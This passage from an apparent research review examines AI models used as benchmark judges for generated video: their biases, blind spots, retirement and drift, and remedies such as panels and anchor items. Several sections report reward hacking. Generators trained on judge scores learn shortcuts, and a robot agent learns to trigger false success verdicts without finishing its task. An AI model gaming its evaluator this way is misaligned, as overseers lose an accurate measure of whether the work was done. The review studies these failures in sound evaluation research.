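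The quality scores, from 1 to 5, are less reassuring. For delivered videos, the correlation with the human ranking is 0.98 for the Argon panel, 0.90 for the Sol panel and only 0.80 for the Flash panel. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a 4 about 70% of the time, which left the top five systems within 0.06 points of one another. As the only judge, it would have ranked DeepSeek second and GPT-6 Astra third, whereas people ranked DeepSeek fifth and GPT-6 Astra first. This would have been hard to predict, because Flash was the panel that agreed with people most often on single pairs, if its many ties are left out. A team that chose its judge by that measure would have picked the panel whose ranking was furthest from the human one.

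### When the judge decides who wins

Awuni and colleagues tested how much a panel's make-up affects its decisions by comparing other panels with a balanced one, which had one judge from each of four open-weight families. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Panels drawn from a single family differed more often, in 22.1% of comparisons for Qwen and 58.3% for Gemma, though Gemma's figure mostly reflects its tendency to choose whichever answer comes first. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. The judges also gave their own family a 6.7-point lift, which is most likely to change the order of models that rank close together. The lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the AlpacaEval top ten, although the two quantities are only roughly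 comparable.

Because this kind of bias doesn't average out, collecting more data can make the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose system A's videos are truly 0.05 points better than system B's on a five-point scale, about the gap between the two leaders on VibeVideoBench's delivered videos, and the only judge gives B 0.2 points too many, roughly what GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own videos. B will then appear 0.15 points ahead on average. If the judge's random error on a single video is typically 0.6 points and follows a normal distribution, the chance that A correctly comes out ahead is as follows.

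| Videos per system | Unbiased judge | Judge that adds 0.2 to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 43% |
| 10 | 57% | 29% |
| 100 | 72% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 97% | practically 0% |

With few videos, random error sometimes produces the correct ranking. With a thousand, the 95% margin of error on the difference is only about 0.05 points, so B's false lead of 0.15 would appear statistically significant on the leaderboard.

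### Errors that leave no trace

When there is only one judge, readers can't tell from its results which verdicts are wrong. Running the judge again mostly reproduces its biases, and a leaderboard's confidence intervals usually account only for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes. Adding a second judge at least produces disagreements to investigate.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives an example from still images. It compares two ways of getting more correct images from a generator. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a scorer rewards some of the generator's images and training makes similar ones more likely. The second leaves the generator unchanged, has it make 16 images for each prompt, and uses a small multimodal model to pick one. Bhatnagar used two judges, an object detector similar to the training scorer and a multimodal model similar to the picker.

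The detector's scores put the trained generator well ahead, while the multimodal judge's scores showed no difference. Because the two disagreed, Bhatnagar had people check 796 images. They found the trained generator's images correct more often by 5.5 percentage points, about half the gap in the detector's scores. Each judge's scores were too favorable to the method that relied on a scorer of the same kind. A study with only one of these judges would have published the wrong gap, with nothing in its data to prompt a check. Using a different model as judge didn't prevent this. The picker was InternVL3.5-8B and the judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, although the picker's language component also came from the Qwen3 family.

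Some of a judge's blind spots can be found only by planting errors. Diao and colleagues damaged videos in ten ways, with 15 videos for each kind of damage, and gave them to Gemini 4 Argon without disclosing the damage. Its reports identified every blurred picture, every frozen picture and every soundtrack taken from another task, but a silent stretch in only 7 of 15 cases. When the sound ran half a second or one and a half seconds late, no report mentioned the delay, and many praised the synchronisation.

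Detecting a fault didn't always change the verdict either. When the researchers swapped the two halves of a video, every report described the order as wrong, yet most of the rubric checks that should have failed still passed. If Argon had been the only judge and nobody had run this test, video agents would have appeared to have solved the problem of late sound.

### Training against the judge

A blind spot does more harm once developers start optimising for the judge's score. Some do this without any training, by generating several videos and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose one video in 20 has a fault, and the judge wrongly scores these videos above all the others. If the developer generates 16 videos and keeps the best, there is a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) that at least one has the fault, in which case a faulty video is kept. A fault in 5% of the generated videos then appears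 in more than half of those the developer keeps, and the average score rises.

*Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (2025) uses multimodal models' scores to steer a video generator during generation. It argues that models such as Gemini and GPT-4o agree with people better than older metrics do, so raising their scores should improve what people see. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but the paper also examines the videos on which Gemini and people disagreed most. In one, a woman in a fashion portrait has no arms. People gave it 1.2 out of 5 and Gemini gave it 8 out of 10, possibly because Gemini mistook the background pattern for a curtain hiding her arms. Such cases barely affect a correlation over a whole dataset, but a search for high scores will tend to find them.

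Training a generator on the scores adds a further risk, because the judge's fault can affect every video the generator makes. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes a video generator on feedback from a frozen multimodal model about prompt match, physics and visual quality. It reports consistent gains on all three, but the generator collapses if training continues beyond about 3,000 steps. The gains were also measured by learned models, and the human study compared the fine-tuned generator only with the original. The human study therefore supports the claim that the training helped, but not the comparisons with rival methods.

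*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025), which trains the generators Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo, describes two recurring failures. The generator takes shortcuts when the reward combines several goals, and the reward distinguishes less well between the generator's videos as training goes on. The second failure would also affect a leaderboard, because once several developers have trained against similar judges, their systems may all score so near the top of the scale that the judge's remaining errors determine the ranking.

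The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that image generators trained on aesthetic rewards tend to learn shortcuts such as oversaturated colours and extreme contrast, while those trained on rewards for matching the prompt deform objects, for instance by distorting lettering so that text-recognition software reads it more easily. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found high-scoring images with unrealistic artefacts in every setting it tested. Combining several rewards reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

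The most complete failure comes from robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent to assemble a nut using only rewards from a multimodal model. The model often reported success before the nut was in place, and the agent learned to trigger those false reports. Its reward kept rising, but it never completed the task. The researchers could tell because they compared the model's verdicts with the true reward from the environment. On a benchmark of generated rollouts judged by the same model, the agent would have appeared to improve steadily. *World-Gymnast* already trains a robot policy on GPT-4o's verdicts. If GPT-4o also scored that policy on a leaderboard, the score would be weak evidence of whether the robot works.

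Training a model on judges' scores doesn't always teach it to exploit their mistakes. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) trains models to write code for short animations. Three multimodal models answer between 4 and 12 questions about each result, and their majority vote sets the reward. People agreed with the judges 88.2% of the time before the reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it. That figure should have dropped if the training had mainly exploited the judges' mistakes, so this is good evidence that it didn't. However, the agreement rate doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict when people disagreed with them. If most of the 11.3% of disagreements after training were passes that people would have failed, the true improvement would be smaller than the judges' scores suggest. The method also used three judges, so its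 results don't show that relying on one would be safe.

*RewardDance* (ByteDance, 2025) makes the stronger claim that its large reward models resolve the problem. The main evidence is that the scores these models gave stayed varied late in training, whereas a generator that has learned to exploit its reward model usually produces uniform, high-scoring output. This rules out one kind of failure, but a generator could still make varied videos that all share a fault the reward model can't detect.

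### What changes when the judge is closed

Everything so far could happen with an open-weight judge too. A closed one makes some of these problems harder to detect and adds others.

Outsiders don't know what data a closed model was trained on, and that data may include the samples used to test it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, using scorers trained on public human ratings of image captions. One training set contained 68.4% of the samples in another collection's test set, nearly always with the same ratings. They then retrained the scorers without the duplicates. For one scorer, Pearl, the duplicates had raised agreement with people only on the duplicated samples, and the gain grew with every pass through the training data. For another, the gain was under one point.

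Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can do the same for GPT-4o or Gemini. Even if a benchmark's judge agrees with people on a public set of rated videos, those ratings could have been in its training data. This may be rare, and new human ratings avoid the problem, but outsiders can't check for it with old ones.

Many closed models also return only text or the probabilities of a few candidate words. This can rule out Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no scoring and Awuni and colleagues' test of whether judges favour predictable text. Both need probabilities that anyone can read from a model whose weights they have downloaded.

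The vendor also sets the price. VibeVideoBench uses Gemini 4 Argon as both an agent and a judge. As an agent, it cost $2.94 per task at a promotional price. Diao and colleagues estimate that the same work would cost about $5.90 at the announced regular price. If the judging price rose in the same way, anyone adding a system to the leaderboard would pay about twice as much for that judge as the original researchers did.

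Cost also pushes benchmark makers towards a single judge. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, tested language models on long professional documents, such as summaries of legal cases. They knew that using judges from several families was advised, but used only GPT-4o, partly to save money. They had already switched another part of the scoring to an open-weight model because GPT-4o was too expensive to run on every system's answers. *PhyMetric* (2026), a benchmark for the physics of generated video, reverses the usual roles by taking its standard scores from an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, and using GPT-5.4 only as a cross-check. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

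A hosted judge also raises a privacy problem, because someone has to send the vendor every video it scores. A robotics company might have to send footage of a customer's home or factory, or of an unannounced product. Ruan and colleagues keep the data for four of their eleven tasks private, but they still have to give GPT-4o the relevant parts of the reference answers for it to score anything. OpenAI doesn't necessarily keep the material or train on it, but the researchers have to rely on its terms. They could avoid this by running a judge on their own machines.

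Finally, the judge's vendor often makes some of the systems being judged. *Apple-π* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether generators understand mechanics, such as how a ball rolls off a ramp. Two of the eleven systems it tests, Veo 3.1 and Nano Banana 2, are also Google's. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first with 0.704 and Nano Banana 2 second with 0.699. With a gap of only 0.005, even a very slight bias for or against Google's systems could have decided first place.

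A vendor with its own video generator would have an advantage over rivals even if its judge scored every video fairly. It can run the judge at cost as often as it likes, and can train its generator against the judge before rivals get access.

### Why the ranking often survives

The best argument against these concerns is that changing the judge often changes the results very little. *Apple-π* rescored part of its results for seven of the eleven systems with the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-30B. The two judges' average scores for the seven systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.93. With seven systems and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.93 means that two pairs of adjacent systems swapped places and the other three systems kept their ranks.

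The two judges ranked the systems in the same order on two of the benchmark's five parts, choosing the right formula and generating the full motion. On the part where systems had to isolate the objects in a scene, the rank correlation was only 0.71. The open-weight judge was also sometimes more lenient towards motion that looked plausible but broke the laws of physics, which is a serious weakness in a physics benchmark. *Apple-π* claims only that the broad tiers hold across judges, and its evidence supports that.

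About 58% of the score for full motion comes from measurements of pixels, positions and speeds, which don't depend on the judge, so the two judges were bound to agree to some extent if the comparison used complete scores. The systems' scores also range from 0.177 to 0.704 on the full leaderboard, and almost any sensible judge can order systems that far apart.

Ruan and colleagues defend their choice of GPT-4o in a similar way. On four tasks, its verdicts agreed with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash at a kappa of 0.81 to 0.89, far higher than the 0.42 to 0.54 between VibeVideoBench's panels. Its scores also correlated at 0.88 with those of the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. But their judge compares short texts with an expert's reference answer. Most generated videos have no such reference, so these figures are a poor guide to how interchangeable video judges are.

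VibeVideoBench provides the more relevant test. Removing judges from each system's own family did not change its ranking, but it cut top-ranked GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.034 to 0.018 points and lowered the estimated probability that Astra is really ahead from 91% to 74%.

Some of the stability also comes from how missing videos are scored. The main ranking gives a missing video zero regardless of the panel, and the systems differed greatly in how many videos they delivered. The correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between panels include those zeros. For only the videos that the judges watched, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.83 to 0.93, which is still high. The lower range is the one to expect in a benchmark where every system always delivers a video.

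A single judge is therefore fairly safe for separating strong systems from weak ones when the score gaps are several times larger than its known biases and the benchmark has hundreds of items. It is poorly suited to choosing between two leading systems, setting a pass mark, judging a single video, or scoring any system trained against a similar judge.

A ranking may be wrong even when different judges agree on it, because judges can share an error. All three VibeVideoBench panels scored GPT-5.6 Sol's delivered videos between 0.2 and 0.3 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but human annotators who compared the two systems blind found no clear difference.

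## What happens to a benchmark when its judge is changed or withdrawn?

A benchmark with a closed judge depends on the vendor to keep running the same model. The vendor can retire the model, announce a replacement, or change it without telling anyone. Retirement is obvious because scoring stops. After a replacement or an unannounced change, scoring continues, but the new scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

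### Aliases and snapshots

Benchmark software calls a hosted model by name. The name can refer to a snapshot, which is a dated and nominally fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or it can be an alias such as gpt-4o, which the vendor can switch from one snapshot to another. After a switch, software that uses the alias keeps working, but a different model does the judging.

Changes to the judge affected video question-answering benchmarks early on. In these benchmarks, a model answers in free text, and GPT-3.5, which reads only text, decides whether the answer is correct. In *FreeVA*, Wu (2024) warned that the alias gpt-3.5-turbo had pointed to three versions in turn and that the version strongly affected the results. Two papers published a few months apart could therefore name the same judge but have used different versions of it.

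A benchmark can avoid this by naming a snapshot, but only if the vendor offers one. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), Liu, Wu and Fang used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in April and May 2026. Only OpenAI offered dated snapshots of the models they used, and even OpenAI may not do so for every model. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer's list of available models gives a date for GPT-5.5 but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fu and colleagues use as their judge and VibeVideoBench uses as one of its judges.

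### Retirement

OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has a shutdown date, and the model keeps working until that date. Lushtaku and colleagues list the original default judges of several chat benchmarks. The table shows these judges with the shutdown dates from OpenAI's *Deprecations* of August 2026 and its updated list from November.

| Benchmark | Original default judge | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
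| AlpacaEval | gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 26 March 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo) | 26 March 2026 |
| MT-Bench | gpt-4, an alias for gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4.1 (Gemini 2.5 on the official leaderboard) | 14 January 2027 |

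The August page lists both March and October shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, but a developer reported on the forum in the spring that it was already unavailable. OpenAI shut down the last GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, from April 2024, in October. Two GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are still available in early December 2026, but OpenAI will shut them all down on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six on the same page for generally available models.

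OpenAI will also retire o3 and the original GPT-5, both newer models, on 11 December 2026. In He and colleagues' comparison of nine judges, o3 agreed with people best. The GPT-5 snapshot will have lasted 16 months, compared with 29 for the first GPT-4o snapshot. If a team takes half a year to build and publish a benchmark around a new model, it may have less than a year before the judge is retired.

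OpenAI has withdrawn at least two of the models used to judge the video question-answering benchmarks. Wu's experiments used a GPT-3.5 snapshot from June 2023, which OpenAI withdrew in September 2024. *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024) cites Wu's warning and names a later snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, to keep comparisons fair. *Free Video-LLM* (2024) uses the same snapshot, which OpenAI shut down on 23 October 2026. Naming a snapshot protected these papers from changes to the model behind an alias, but OpenAI could still withdraw the snapshot itself.

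Benchmarks for generated video have the same problem. *Video-Bench* chose its judge from three dated versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI lists three such versions; it has withdrawn one and will withdraw the other two in January. After that, nobody will be able to use the original judge to score a new video generator on *Video-Bench*.

When a judge is withdrawn, people can still use its published scores to compare the old systems with one another. To add a new system, the benchmark's makers have to choose another judge and rescore everything, which requires the old outputs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard distribute stored answers from their baseline models, so those can be rescored. If the makers of a video benchmark kept only the scores, they may be unable to recreate the videos, because video generators are withdrawn too. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its video generator Sora 2 for removal from its API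 on 24 September 2026.

Replacing the judge can also change other parts of a benchmark. In Arena-Hard v0.1, the judge writes its own reference answer before comparing two chatbots, so a new judge means a new reference answer. AlpacaEval calculates its scores from the probability of a one-token verdict, and some models don't reveal that probability. Lushtaku and colleagues rebuilt these benchmarks with interchangeable judges and a common prompt, and they warn that their scores aren't directly comparable with the published leaderboards.

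Once a judge model is retired, researchers also can't run new checks on it. If they discover a new bias in 2027, they won't be able to test whether gpt-4-1106-preview had it, even though many published results depend on that model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to suit a small research team.

### Announced replacement

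OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model it retires. For the last two GPT-4o snapshots, it recommends GPT-6 Luna, which did badly as a judge when Han and Kim tested it with reasoning switched off. Luna may do better with reasoning on, and OpenAI's advice is for software in general, not for benchmarks. But a benchmark maker who follows the advice without checking how well Luna judges could end up with a worse judge.

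The recommended replacement for GPT-5 and o3 also changed, from GPT-5.6 Sol in August to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. Two teams that moved the same benchmark to the recommended model a few months apart would have different judges.

Replacing a judge with a better one can make old and new scores impossible to compare. Liu, Wu and Fang audited a judge that decides whether a database query does what the user asked. The old judge, GPT-4o mini, and a newer one, GPT-5.4 mini, assessed the same 234 queries, of which people considered 192 correct. The published error rates imply that the old judge accepted 50 (21%) and the new one 198 (85%). A team that looked only at the pass rate would think its system had improved enormously, although the queries were identical. The jump would be smaller on ordinary queries, because the researchers deliberately included many that the old judge had rejected. On a random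 sample, the new judge agreed with people more closely than the old one did (kappa of 0.67 versus 0.42).

Sunkavalli's audit of essay grading measured such shifts most carefully. It compared five pairs of model versions on the same Portuguese essays, scored out of 1,000.

| Old and new version | Shift in average score | Change in weighted kappa with human grades (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
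| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Their direction was unpredictable even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and equally good essays the next year with Sonnet 4.6, its pupils would have appeared to get worse by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-graded essays removed this false decline on average, though a typical error of about 7 points remained.

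The results refuted one of the hypotheses that Sunkavalli had fixed in advance, called "silent drift". It was that an update would change how harsh the judge was but leave its agreement with people the same to within 0.02. "Silent" meant that a team watching only agreement would miss the change, not that the vendor had failed to announce it. Harshness did change in all five pairs. The hypothesis failed because agreement also clearly changed in four of them and was too uncertain in the fifth to count as unchanged, so its failure is not evidence that judges are stable.

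The audit therefore provides little evidence about unannounced changes. Sunkavalli checked for them by having every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during the collection, but the only problem reported was the loss of access to one judge. The provider restricted Sonnet 4 as a legacy model partway through the study, and all 12 requests to it failed. The audit has Sonnet 4's scores for the Portuguese essays but not for the English ones.

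### A disputed unannounced change

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (June 2026), Liu blamed an unannounced update of GPT-4o for reversing an experimental result, although both batches of runs had named the same snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. If OpenAI did change that snapshot, a benchmark's judge can change even when the benchmark names a snapshot.

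The experiment used an agent with 11 strategies for prompting the model DeepSeek-chat, such as asking it to work step by step or to use analogies. In each round, the agent picked a strategy at random, according to the strategies' current weights. DeepSeek-chat answered a question once with that strategy and once with a fixed one, and GPT-4o chose the better answer. The agent then raised or lowered the weight of the strategy it had picked.

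Liu wanted to know whether habits learned on one kind of task carried over to another. One agent trained on text tasks and then on visual tasks (mostly described in words), and another trained only on the visual ones. The measure was

γ = (distance between the two agents' final weights) / (length of the second agent's weight vector).

The measure is 0 if the two sets of weights are identical. It averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May, but the same procedure gave exactly 0 in all eight runs in June. Liu called a silent model update the only plausible explanation.

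An exact zero suggests a fault instead. The agents pick strategies at random, so two of them should end up with at least slightly different weights, whatever the judge prefers. Even a judge that answered at random left the weights clearly uneven in Liu's baseline. Identical weights would be much more likely if the agents had never updated them because no usable verdicts had arrived, for example after failed requests. Liu excluded another GPT-4o run, with perfectly even weights and zero accuracy, as a "data artifact". Exact zeros also appeared in 29 of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers and in 25 of 30 with a model from Alibaba, so the experiment's own software may have a problem.

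Access is another weak point, because Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, api2d, rather than OpenAI directly. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, and tested three in depth. Of the 24 models they checked on these services, 11 failed a test comparing their answers with the real model's known patterns. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through each reseller. These findings may not apply to api2d, but they show why a model's name is weak evidence of which model answered.

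The effect returned on 27 June, when Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot name through a second intermediary, DMXAPI. Five runs averaged 1.25, and none gave zero. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot before the earlier June runs, it would have had to change it back within weeks, unless the two services were using different models. The paper calls a DMXAPI run an official replication, but its list of limitations says that Liu did not attempt one.

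The case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI altered a dated snapshot, though it doesn't rule that out. The judge's raw replies from June would help settle the question, since they would show whether GPT-4o had changed its verdicts or returned none. Nobody could make that check on a benchmark that stores only final scores.

### Did the judge change, or the system?

When a system's score falls, either the system has got worse or the judge has become harsher. Many video generators are hosted, as the judge is, so both can change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with anchor items, a fixed set of human-scored outputs that the current judge rescores from time to time. The outputs and their human scores never change, so apart from random error, any change in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge.

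Suppose a benchmark keeps 100 anchor videos and tests an online video generator with the same 100 prompts in March and September. The anchors' average score falls from 3.6 to 3.3, and the average for the generator's new videos falls from 4.0 to 3.5. If the judge became equally harsh towards all videos, then

change in the generator = −0.5 − (−0.3) = −0.2.

The judge accounts for more than half of the apparent decline, and the remaining 0.2 is also uncertain. If the judge's score typically varies between the two dates by 0.5 for a single anchor and 1.0 for a single prompt, the standard errors of the two average changes are 0.05 and 0.1. Their combined error is √(0.05² + 0.1²), or about 0.11, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.22, so the generator may not have changed at all.

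The subtraction also fails if the judge became harsher towards some videos than others. Suppose it now scores strong videos 0.5 lower and weak ones 0.1 lower. The average score of an anchor set that is half strong and half weak would fall by 0.3, while a generator that makes only strong videos would lose 0.5 without getting any worse. If the benchmark has kept the generator's March videos, it can avoid this problem by having the September judge score them too, so that the same judge scores both sets. This comparison needs no human ratings, but they are still useful for finding out whether the judge now agrees more or less with people.

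Smaller changes take more anchors to detect. In Sunkavalli's audit, rescoring 20 essays with both versions of the judge would have detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

Teams that watch scores continuously face a further problem, because a test repeated after every new score will eventually give a false alarm. Li tried a common method, a significance test at the 5% level on the most recent scores. On one dataset, it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative resembles a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a stake of 1 and, to detect a harsher judge, multiplies it after each anchor by

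1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap),

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, these factors average 1, and the stake has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone looks. If the judge has become harsher, the factors average more than 1 and the stake grows. A second series of bets looks for leniency.

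A separate monitor tracks the system's new outputs. If the anchors trigger an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the other monitor does, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. This holds even if the system has also changed, because a changed judge makes the other alarm untrustworthy. In the worked example, the rule would therefore attribute the change to the judge and leave the remaining 0.2 unexplained.

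Li tested this on written answers and summaries, and simulated a judge update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. With 200 anchors, and one rescored after every five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Too few anchors can also lead to the wrong conclusion. When Li made the judge artificially harsher on the first dataset, the method with the smaller set of anchors attributed the change to the system rather than the judge in 48 of 60 runs.

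Anchors can also become unrepresentative. Li notes that a pooled set is less likely to reveal a change that affects only one kind of item. If a video benchmark's anchors all come from 2024 generators, with faults like melted hands and flickering backgrounds, a new judge may score them the same as the old one did but score videos with the subtler faults of newer generators differently.

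## How can a benchmark use model judges without depending on one?

A benchmark depends less on its model judge when it uses ordinary code for some of the checks. Code can measure a video's length or resolution exactly, costs almost nothing to run, and will give the same result in ten years.

Software can do much more when the correct outcome is known. *Apple-π* has a reference video of how each ball or block should move. A segmentation model marks the pixels that the moving objects cover in the generated video and in the reference. The software then divides the number of pixels marked in both by the number marked in either. It does this once for the whole area the objects covered during the video, and again for each moment separately. If a ball follows the right path but arrives half a second late, it scores well on the first measure and badly on the second, whereas a model judge might just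 call the motion plausible.

These measurements also have errors. The segmentation model can lose an object, and estimates of speed are noisy in real footage. *Apple-π* limits these errors by using only spheres, cubes, cylinders and cones in front of a fixed camera, and 243 of its 400 cases come from a simulator that records every position. The judge still supplies a large share of the score for full motion. A generated video of hands, pipettes and transparent tubes is much harder to measure, and there is rarely one correct recording to compare it with. Fixed rules can also reject good work, as WebArena's programs did. Code is best for requirements with one right answer, and many other requirements still need the judge.

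### Panels

In 2024, Verga and others proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different developers and averaging their verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports that these panels beat single large judges across six datasets.

A panel dilutes any bias that only one judge has. If GPT-5.6 Sol scores its own videos 0.2 points too high and three other judges score them without bias, the average is only 0.05 points too high. When scoring a system, the benchmark can also leave out the judge made by that system's developer, provided it first corrects for differences in leniency between judges.

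Koyama and colleagues tested Pomms, a panel of several models, on image captions. Its score is a weighted combination of the models' scores, with the weights fitted to human ratings of about 26,000 captions. The table shows the panel's agreement with human ratings as they added models. Agreement is measured as rank correlation, multiplied by 100, on two collections of rated captions.

| Models in the panel | Self-preference | Agreement, Nebula | Agreement, Flickr8k-Expert |
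|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| The same plus Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| The same plus LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| The same plus DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |
| The same plus Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 57.0 | 59.6 |

Adding a second judge, InternVL, made self-preference worse, probably because InternVL had the strongest self-preference of the 12 models. Koyama and colleagues chose the five-model version, whose score is closest to zero. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on Nebula and slightly less well on Flickr8k-Expert. A score near zero can hide preferences in both directions. The five-model version still overrated captions by DeepSeek-VL2 (0.67) and underrated those by LLaVA-OneVision (−0.90), although both models were on the panel. Using this panel also means the benchmark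 has to run five models instead of one.

One judge that fails completely can distort a panel's average score. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes software that records a zero whenever it can't read a judge's reply. Suppose three judges give a video 4, 4 and 5, but the software can't read the third reply. The average falls from 4.3 to 2.7, while the median stays at 4. Across 13 open-weight judges of written answers, the average failure rate was 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of the multilingual prompts.

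Acharya and colleagues recommend combining the judges' scores with the geometric median. Each judge's scores on all the criteria are treated as one point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to them, so a minority of broken judges can move it only a limited distance. Most of the evidence comes from scores that the researchers deliberately corrupted, and the plain average is more accurate when the judges' errors are only random noise. Unreadable replies can be handled more simply, by counting them as missing and asking again.

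### Why nine judges can be worth two

Neither an average nor a median can remove a mistake that most judges share. Kohli measured how often judges share mistakes, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label.

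If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they provide as much information as this number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

Kohli found a φ of 0.39. The table shows what the formula gives for that value and for two others.

| Judges on the panel | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
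| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and five would have been nearly as good. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same quality. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

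Choosing judges from different developers helped only a little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

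Part of the correlation may come from ambiguous items. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, and on the rest a judge could be "wrong" while matching the label chosen by a sizeable minority. But even on those 179 clear pairs, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, and on a separate test that compared chatbot answers, to 2.0. The study doesn't cover video, where errors could be even more alike because judges that receive the same sampled frames will all miss an event that falls between those frames.

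None of this makes a single judge the better choice, because a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best and might pick the worst without them. A panel can also reduce self-preference even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A team with a small budget for human review could spend it on items that split the panel, since in Kohli's main test the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items but on only 63.1% of the others.

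### Open-weight and specialised judges

A panel of closed models can still be lost when vendors withdraw the models. A benchmark's makers can avoid this by using an open-weight judge and keeping its weights, its prompt and the software that runs it. They can then reproduce its verdicts, though the verdicts may still be wrong.

Lushtaku and colleagues tested whether open-weight judges were less accurate than closed ones by comparing their verdicts with users' votes on pairs of chatbot answers. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B had a kappa of 0.17 and cost $0.25 per 1,000 verdicts. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash had the same kappa and cost $0.47. These kappas are low partly because the votes are subjective. When the researchers labelled 200 pairs themselves, they reached only 0.2. The closed judges in this test were inexpensive models, so the result doesn't show that open-weight models can match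 the strongest closed ones.

Open weights also have a drawback, because any developer can run the judge as often as they like and train a video generator against it. A benchmark's maintainers can partly guard against this by rescoring the top systems with a second, unannounced judge.

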